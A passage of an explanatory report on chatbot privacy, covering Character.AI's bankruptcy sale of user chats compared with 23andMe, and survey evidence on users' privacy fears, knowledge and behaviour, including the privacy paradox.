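The closest earlier case is the genetic testing company 23andMe, which filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data from over 15 million people. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Sale of 23andMe’s Genetic Data*, Texas and the US Trustee asked for an ombudsman, and Texas pointed out that the company had admitted falling behind on customers' deletion requests. The company had at first planned to do without an ombudsman, according to the law firm White and Williams. It then proposed a "customer data representative", which Foley Hoag's *23andMe Bankruptcy Update* (2025) presents as an attempt to get by with less oversight.

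The drug company Regeneron won the first auction, but a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, won another round of bidding with $305 million. The judge approved the sale that June. The new owner committed to keeping the existing privacy policy and letting customers delete their data. By then, about 1.9 million customers had asked 23andMe to delete theirs.

| | 23andMe, 2025 | Character.AI, as of 2 December 2026 |
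|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Over 15 million customers | More than 21 million US accounts, less the under-18s |
| Company's first position | No ombudsman needed | Its policy already allowed the transfer |
| Ombudsman | Yes | Yes |
| Winning bid | $305 million | Over $32 million |
| Buyer | Non-profit led by the co-founder | New company backed by an investment firm |
| Buyer's commitments | Keep the privacy policy and honour deletion | None in the November contract; a public statement that it will maintain standards |
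| Court approval | June 2025 | Pending |

Both companies resisted independent scrutiny until officials demanded it. So did the cryptocurrency lender Celsius, which went bankrupt in 2022 with financial data on about 600,000 customers. Celsius argued that its sale would comply with its existing privacy policy, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025). 23andMe's customers came out of its bankruptcy fairly well, partly by luck, because its founder wanted the company back and outbid a drug company. Character.AI has no such buyer, so its users have a greater need for written protections.

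### Did the fear come true?

People who worry about chatbots can argue that the provider misused personal data. It put the intimate conversations of millions of people, including children, up for auction without asking their permission, after its chatbots had promised to keep the conversations secret. It first proposed a buyer whose owner it would not name, under a contract that set no limits on what the buyer did with the chats. If the judge approves the sale, about 19 million American accounts will go to a new owner, roughly 30 times the number of chats in all the leaks that have a usable count.

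Sceptics can answer that the legal safeguards worked. Within eight weeks of the filing, an ombudsman was in place, the judge had forced the company to name the backer, and the children's accounts had been excluded from the sale. The adults' chats would go to another company running the same app, much as they would in an ordinary takeover. Nobody has shown that a data broker will see them.

The worried side is right about consent, because users had no say in whether their chats were for sale, and the law would have let the company proceed without an ombudsman if the judge had accepted its reading of its own policy. There is no known victim so far, which supports the sceptics on harm. But the safeguards depended on an unusual amount of attention. Character.AI was already notorious because of the suicides, and 42 attorneys general wanted to protect children. An app with 50,000 adult users could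 probably sell its chats without anyone objecting.

### Whether a large provider could go the same way

OpenAI's policy, like Character.AI's, allows it to pass personal data to a successor in a bankruptcy, but a bankruptcy sale is less likely at the larger companies. Google, Microsoft and Meta have large profits from other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on investors, but if either got into trouble, a takeover would be more likely than an auction of its assets. OpenAI's policy also covers a takeover, and users would then have to rely on the new owner to keep the old promises.

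In an invented example, a companion app with 20 million users has a 10% chance of failing each year, and a provider with 500 million users has a 0.4% chance. Over five years, the app would have a 41% chance of failing and the large provider a 2% chance. The expected number of people affected each year would be two million in both cases. On these figures, an individual has far more reason to worry about the app, while a regulator has equal reason to plan for both.

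The severity differs too. People use a companion app to talk about themselves, often for hours a day, while a typical ChatGPT account contains far more homework and recipes. In *The Ticker Tape*, the law scholar Andelka Phillips, who once reviewed 71 contracts of companies that sell health-related DNA tests, likens companion apps to that industry because both depend on collecting and reusing very intimate data.

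Large AI companies may also bid at such auctions. Smalley reports that Google offered the bankrupt Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data, which it wanted for training models. A failed chatbot's logs would be more useful for training than an airline's files, and Spencer Fane notes that few companies would have told users in their privacy policies that a competitor might train on their data.

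Character.AI's users could still request a copy of their data and delete their accounts in early December, according to Bradbury's *Private chats could be part of this AI company’s bankruptcy sale* (2026). 23andMe's backlog suggests they would be wise not to wait for the hearing. Owners of dormant accounts may have forgotten that they have them.

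## What people say they fear, and how they behave

Few people have had a chat exposed by a leak, a court order or a bankruptcy sale, yet most Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI and privacy. How many say so depends on the question. For *Americans and AI 2026*, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, asked about AI in general (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The following week KFF (2026), a health policy research group, began asking about medical information. In June, Pew's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* covered the same subject with a different question. All three polls used representative samples of American adults.

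Two other surveys are less representative. For *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), Tran, Lu and colleagues recruited ChatGPT users online, and their sample had too many men, Democrats and graduates. DuckDuckGo, which published *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), offers a rival chatbot and advertises its privacy, so the company benefits when people worry.

| Survey | People asked | Question, in brief | Answers |
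|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | Will more use of AI make your personal information more or less secure? | 71% less, 3% more, 10% little difference, 16% unsure |
| KFF, February to March 2026 | 1,343 US adults | How concerned are you about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools? | 77% very or somewhat concerned |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | The 34% of 3,488 US adults who use chatbots for health | How comfortable would you be sharing personal health information with a chatbot? | 29% extremely or very, 42% somewhat, 26% not too or not at all |
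| Tran and colleagues, 2025 | 300 US ChatGPT users | Do you have privacy concerns about your ChatGPT conversations? | Average agreement of 64 out of 100, where 50 is neutral |
| DuckDuckGo, August 2026 | Nearly 2,000 US adults | How do you feel about companies training AI on your chats? | 58% uncomfortable, including 30% very uncomfortable |

### Concerned or comfortable

KFF's 77% combines people who are "very" and "somewhat" concerned, and KFF found similar majorities among those who use AI for health. Pew could have reported that 71% of such users are at least somewhat comfortable sharing health information with a chatbot. Someone who uploads a blood test with mild misgivings counts as both concerned and comfortable, so a privacy campaigner could accurately quote KFF and a chatbot company could accurately quote Pew.

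The 71% who expect their information to become less secure were answering a question that did not mention chatbots or the companies that run them. A person who expects criminals to use AI for scams would give the same answer, so this figure does not measure fear of chatbot providers.

People also express more worry about privacy in general than about their own chats. Tran's 300 participants gave an average of 89 out of 100 to the statement that privacy is important, 75 to the statement that online companies collect too much personal information, and 64 to a statement about their own ChatGPT conversations.

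Tran and colleagues also tested which details of data sharing matter to people. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which somebody received their ChatGPT conversations, and rated how appropriate the sharing was. The scenarios randomly varied the recipient, its country, the purpose, the subject of the chats and the safeguards. Sharing scored about 41 out of 100 even with consent, anonymity and the removal of personal details, and about 34 when the user wasn't told and none of these safeguards applied. The recipient and purpose made no detectable difference, so participants rated sharing with an insurance company about as appropriate as sharing with a hospital.

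This may mean that people object to any sharing, or that they stopped reading closely partway through the 30 similar paragraphs. Either way, the ratings do not match the danger, since an insurer could do far more harm with a diagnosis than a hospital that treats such patients every day.

Polls can measure how many people worry, what they believe and which events they would mind most, but not how likely those events are, because the respondents don't know. To find out whether a fear is proportionate, pollsters would have to ask people to estimate the risk and compare their answers with known figures. For example, they could ask how many of every 100 million ChatGPT users had data disclosed to a government in the second half of 2025, which is about 50 by OpenAI's ordinary counts. None of these five surveys reports such a question, so they cannot show whether the typical worried person overestimates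 the risk.

### What users know

Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, questioned 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least once a week in the summer of 2024. 54% did not know that companies could use their messages to improve a model, 36% knew, and about 10% believed that companies did not do this. 14% knew that they could opt out, and 77% were unsure.

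Two years later, DuckDuckGo found that 53% of Americans did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. The two surveys aren't strictly comparable, because DuckDuckGo's included people who never use chatbots. But neither fits well with the Canadian privacy commissioner's view that the public now has a basic understanding of how companies train AI.

Some mistaken beliefs increase fear. One participant in *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) did not want to say anything that might "get in its algorithm", because a human might eventually forget but "a chatbot will never forget". The chat lasts in the company's log, not in the model's memory, so the participant had reason to be cautious but was mistaken about why.

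Confusion about training can also put people off the tools that protect them. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), participants judged whether various privacy controls would make them willing to use a chatbot for emotional support. The odds of willingness were about 0.31 times as high with an opt-out from training as with controls for deleting data. Many participants did not understand how training works, and some saw the use of their chats for training as a betrayal. Willingness was lowest when chats were processed only on the user's own device, although this is the only one of these controls that keeps them from reaching a provider.

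Other mistaken beliefs reduce fear. Only 25% of DuckDuckGo's respondents knew that courts and police can subpoena chats, and 43% knew none of six basic facts about how companies store, review and disclose them. But most users do not believe their chats are confidential. Tran's participants leaned towards disagreeing that their chats would stay private, with an average score of 40 out of 100. They seem to have a vague distrust without knowing who could get the chats.

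People who rely on deletion may also expect too much of it, since it is neither immediate nor certain. Mireshghallah and Li noted in 2025 that companies kept feedback data for three to ten years even if the user closed the account. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), about half of the participants wanted to know who could see their conversations, and one wanted independent checks that companies delete chats as promised.

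### What people do

Complaints are one sign of what bothers users. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, used a language model to sort the problems people described in Reddit discussions of seven chatbots from ChatGPT's launch to 1 June 2025. Privacy made up 3.85% of the reports, while wrong or unreliable answers made up about 61%. Some privacy complaints were about controls that didn't work as people hoped. One Gemini user said switching off training meant losing all their chat history, which made the product "effectively unusable".

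A sceptic can fairly conclude that users are more often annoyed by their chatbots than alarmed by them. But the 3.85% figure is poor evidence of how often privacy problems occur, because users can easily notice a wrong answer, whereas they can't see a contractor open their chat. The language model's labels matched the researchers' only 87% of the time, so labelling errors could have considerably changed the size of such a small category. Data collection also ended before summer 2025, when shared ChatGPT chats appeared in search results and Anthropic announced its new terms.

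Few people seem to change the default settings. OpenAI told the Canadian regulators that the number who did was negligible, but that figure dates from 2023, and no provider appears to publish a current one. In the study of emotional support, 14% of people asked about the training opt-out said they had used it in such conversations. If only 14% of Britain's weekly users knew in 2024 that they could opt out, probably even fewer had done so.

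More people may opt out when they can see the choice while chatting. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), a small study that put privacy options in a panel beside the chat, four participants opted out of training. A fifth intended to, but decided to keep sharing after reading a description like the one in ChatGPT. This gives some support to the Stanford researchers' objection to the wording of OpenAI's switch.

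People still tell chatbots private things. Of Tran's participants, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health. In KFF's poll, 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information such as test results.

According to DuckDuckGo, 32% of AI users have told a chatbot something they kept from people they trust. This figure is weaker than it sounds because the list of trusted people included colleagues and parents as well as doctors, so someone who asks a chatbot about a rash without mentioning it at work might count.

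Users probably underreport how much sensitive information they share with chatbots. In Grosse and Ebert's survey, 37% of those who used chatbots in their free time said they never typed in anything sensitive. Grosse and Ebert warn that somebody who writes "I'm suffering from depression, what can I do?" may not think of it as sensitive data. In the donated ChatGPT histories, by contrast, about a third of messages contained personal information.

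### The privacy paradox

Researchers call the gap between stated worry and behaviour the privacy paradox. In KFF's poll, for example, 65% of the people who had uploaded medical information to an AI tool said they were concerned about its privacy.

The simplest explanation is that people don't really mind. Telling a pollster that privacy matters requires no sacrifice, while uploading a scan shows what a person will give up for an answer. In an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the economists Susan Athey, Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker found that students readily gave away their friends' email addresses for pizza, even when they had said they cared about privacy. Better information does not necessarily change behaviour. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a study of chatbots in group chats, in which even users who knew a lot about what the bots could see typically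 kept using them because they were useful.

Daniel Solove argued in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) that this reasoning generalises too far. What people do in one situation reflects the risks and benefits they see there, while their general attitude to privacy covers many situations. A woman who tells a chatbot about a lump because she wants to know tonight whether it is urgent has not shown that she would let an insurer read the chat. Solove adds that nobody can manage their privacy settings at hundreds of companies, so failing to do so is not a sign of indifference.

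Alessandro Acquisti and colleagues gave some shoppers an anonymous $10 gift card and offered to swap it for a $12 card that recorded their purchases under their names. About half kept the anonymous card. Other shoppers started with the $12 card and could swap it for the anonymous one, and only about one in ten did. Both groups chose between the same two cards, so their choices depended on which card they started with. By the same reasoning, leaving ChatGPT's training switch on is weak evidence that a person wants OpenAI to train on their chats.

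When the choice is explicit, people's words and actions match better. The average willingness of Tran's participants to give a chatbot access to their email was 17 out of 100, and offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month raised it only to 25. In 2024, about 6% of the British users had connected a chatbot to their email. The two groups were in different countries, and some of the British users may not have known that they could connect one.

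Solove's argument explains why people who use chatbots may still care about privacy, but it doesn't show that they care much. Only a quarter of KFF's uploaders were "very concerned". Uploading a confusing lab result despite a mild worry about privacy is an ordinary trade-off rather than a paradox. The best evidence of indifference would come from users who know that a company trains on their chats, have seen the setting that allows it and still leave it on. The surveys suggest that most users don't know about the training.

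### Questions not asked and secrets told

Too much fear stops people from getting help from chatbots. About half of American adults don't use them, and 54% of these non-users told Gottfried and colleagues that a major reason was concern about how companies or others would use their personal information. They make up about 28% of all adults, or more than 70 million people. Many of them probably wouldn't have used chatbots anyway, since 60% of non-users also gave a lack of interest as a major reason.

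People with few alternatives lose the most by avoiding chatbots. In KFF's poll, about a third of people with household incomes below $40,000 who used AI for health information said a major reason they asked a chatbot was that they could not afford to see a doctor or other provider. Nearly all the people Pew surveyed who got health information from chatbots found it at least somewhat helpful, although patients can't always tell when an answer is wrong.

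The best evidence that fear changes what people look up comes from the months after Edward Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell by nearly 30%. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller fall in Google searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. Neither study followed individuals, so other events may explain part of the change. Both studies also concern fear of a government rather than a company, and nobody appears to have measured a similar fall in questions to chatbots.

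Dana's case shows how such avoidance could do harm. Ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to a dangerous level. Suppose Dana has a headache, no pharmacist to ask and too much fear of leaks to ask a chatbot. Based on the known leaks, the average user has about a one in 90,000 chance a year of having a high-risk chat exposed. Suppose other routes of exposure make it ten times as likely, and all of that risk comes from this one question. Not asking would make sense only if exposure were 9,000 times as bad as going without the answer. Losing a job is not as bad as being poisoned, though it may well be 9,000 times as bad as not knowing which film to watch.

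People in legal disputes are harmed most by fearing too little, like the financial executive Bradley Heppner, who typed his possible defences into Claude. Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Know Your Secrets* (2026) describes a *Washington Post* investigation that found a dozen legal proceedings over two years in which chatbot logs appeared in public court records. In many of them, investigators took the logs from users' devices instead of asking the company. That is very few cases compared with the hundreds of millions of users, though reporters may have missed some, and chats can influence a settlement without appearing in a public file.

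People lose little by correcting this kind of misplaced trust. If Dana knew that an employer's lawyers could demand relevant chats, Dana could still ask about the ibuprofen and save any complaints about the supervisor for a lawyer.
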